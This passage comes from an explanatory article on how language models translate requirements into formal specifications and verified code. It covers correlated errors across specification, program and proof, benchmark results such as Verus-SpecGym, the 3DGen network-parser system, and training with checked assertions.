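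The testing software can also fail. Of 756 attempts on VERINA, the evaluator recorded 185 passes and 469 failures, and gave no result for the rest. At least 357 of the failures involved errors in the testing software. In one case, a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates scored zero on all 20 tests because Lean could not evaluate it. The study therefore gives no reliable success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its testing errors are a reason to be careful with low scores elsewhere.

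### When one misreading passes every check

If a single model writes the specification, the code and the proof, one misreading can affect all three. Suppose a model reads the pairs problem as "no two even numbers together". It writes that as the specification, along with a program that returns (4, 5) and (3, 6) and a valid proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program doesn't do what the problem asked.

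The risk depends on how closely the errors are linked. Let m be the chance that the specification misreads the requirement, and let c be the chance that, when it does, the program makes a matching mistake. Then

chance of a verified but wrong program = m × c

Suppose the specification has a 10% chance of misstating a requirement (m = 10%). If the program comes from a separate reading with the same error rate, the chance that both contain the same error is at most about 1%. If the program always repeats the specification's error (c = 100%), that chance is 10%.

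*Verus-SpecGym* provides some evidence about c for separate attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex also wrote Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153 of them (82%). In most of these cases, then, the model could solve the problem but failed to state the requirement in logic.

That is encouraging, but those programs came from separate runs. If a model writes a program to satisfy its own specification and repairs both until the verifier accepts them, it could easily end up with the same error in both. The copied mistakes in Wang and colleagues' study show how errors in a program can carry over into its specification.

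### Separate models, hidden code and outside answers

Using several models helps less than it would if their failures were unrelated. At least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a passing specification for 486 of the 581 problems, and all three failed on the other 95. If their failures were unrelated, all three would have failed on only about 27 problems, based on their individual scores. Some problems are harder for every model, which explains part of the difference.

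Different models can also make the same omission. In one problem, at least n − 1 of the n given rectangles share a point, and the program must find such a point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini wrote preconditions that checked the rectangles' coordinates but omitted the guarantee that such a point exists. Verification would probably expose this omission, because no program can find a point that doesn't exist, but a shared omission in a postcondition could go unnoticed.

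Hiding the code should stop a model from copying the code's mistakes into the specification. Wang and colleagues tried hiding it for 500 correct programs, giving the models only the requirement and the function's name, inputs and output type. The share of specifications that Frama-C could verify fell from 18.5% to 9.3%, and to zero for programs with nested loops, since a model can hardly write an invariant for a loop it can't see.

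The team also tried a two-stage compromise, in which the model first worked out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, then saw the code and wrote the full specification. Across the three models' 2,709 attempts on incorrect programs, this raised the number of consistent specifications only from 676 to 680. Rounds of repair, with feedback from the verifier and a model judge, raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them. The model could still change its first-stage answer after seeing the code. ATLAS prevents this by freezing the specification before anyone writes the program. A similar rule might help here, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

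Independent tests are the best-supported check on a specification, provided they include examples of incorrect behaviour. With only examples of correct behaviour, GPT-5.3-Codex would have appeared to succeed on 76.6% of the tasks instead of 57.8%. *Verus-SpecGym* estimates that a few dozen tests of each kind would catch most of the errors that the full set catches, so the number needed is manageable. Finding someone to write them is harder. Codeforces has contestants who enjoy breaking each other's programs, but most software projects have no such group, and a model that writes its own tests may repeat its misreading of the requirements in them.

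A person could settle the pairs problem by answering whether 3 and 6 may form a pair. TiCoder generates this kind of question about programs. To find the question, a tool needs a second specification that treats (3, 6) differently, which repeated attempts by the same model might supply. GPT-5.3-Codex tried every problem three times and passed at least once on 439 problems, but all three times on only 202. On the other 237, it wrote both a passing and a failing specification, so comparing its attempts could have exposed the error. GPT-4 likewise wrote a postcondition for each reading of "remove duplicates" in Endres and colleagues' study. None of these experiments asked people such questions.

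### Why network formats went well

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, a much older model, to turn internet standards into the 20 verified parsers mentioned earlier. Flaws in handwritten parsers can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2019, programmers fixed an out-of-bounds access that had been in Linux's code for reading TCP headers for nearly 20 years.

One agent in the system reads the standard and explains it to a second, which describes the format in a small language called 3D. A third runs the tools and reports errors. A test generator then uses an SMT solver to find a packet that the description accepts and one that it rejects. It can also look for a packet that one candidate description accepts and another rejects. Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, labels each packet as valid or invalid, and the agents revise the description until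 it matches the labels. Finally, a verified tool called EverParse generates C code that accepts exactly the messages that the description allows.

Several things made this task easier than most. The requirement already existed in writing, and the model's reading of it could be checked against Wireshark, established software whose results don't depend on the model. The manual for the 3D language is only about 2,000 lines long, and the language describes little besides message formats, so the solver can usually compare two descriptions completely. The model also never writes the parser, so although it can misread the requirement and get the description wrong, it can't repeat the mistake in a separately written program or proof.

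Those verdicts were sometimes wrong. In 11 cases the system found rules in the standards that Wireshark doesn't enforce. Fakhoury and colleagues also compared the system's descriptions of seven formats with ones that EverParse's developers had written by hand. They found three faulty descriptions by the developers, and two by the system that agreed with Wireshark but lacked a necessary rule. They warn against simply matching the behaviour of an older tool.

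Tests that only accept or reject packets also miss some errors. TCP sends the more significant byte of a two-byte number first. If a description reverses the order, a maximum segment size of 1,460 is read as 46,085. Where a field may hold any number, the correct and reversed descriptions accept the same packets, so finding the error requires checking the value each one reads.

### Too few pairs to learn from

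Training might make models better at this translation, but it needs checked pairs of requirements and specifications. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) shows one way to produce checked examples, using assertions placed at important points inside a program. The method starts with a human-written program that passes more than 30 tests, then creates faulty versions that pass some tests and fail others. A model proposes assertions, and the pipeline keeps an annotated program only if its assertions hold on the correct runs and catch enough of the faulty ones.

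Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 out of 1 for assertions that hold on correct runs and 0.26 for assertions that catch faulty ones. Across the Qwen models that Le-Anh and colleagues trained, the first score rose by as much as 56% and the second by as much as 358%. Each training example needs a correct program and a good set of tests, so the method can't provide examples for requirements that nobody has implemented. The assertions also describe how one solution works, so they may be stricter than the requirement.

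The specifications that passed in *Verus-SpecGym* could also serve as training pairs. The three strongest models produced them for 486 problems, whereas VeruSyn generated 6.9 million verified programs. A verifier can keep checking new programs and proofs as long as computing power is available, but each new pair needs outside evidence of what a person wanted. For contest problems, that evidence comes from official answers and years of attacks by other contestants, while for a rule about who may read a medical record, it has to come from the hospital.
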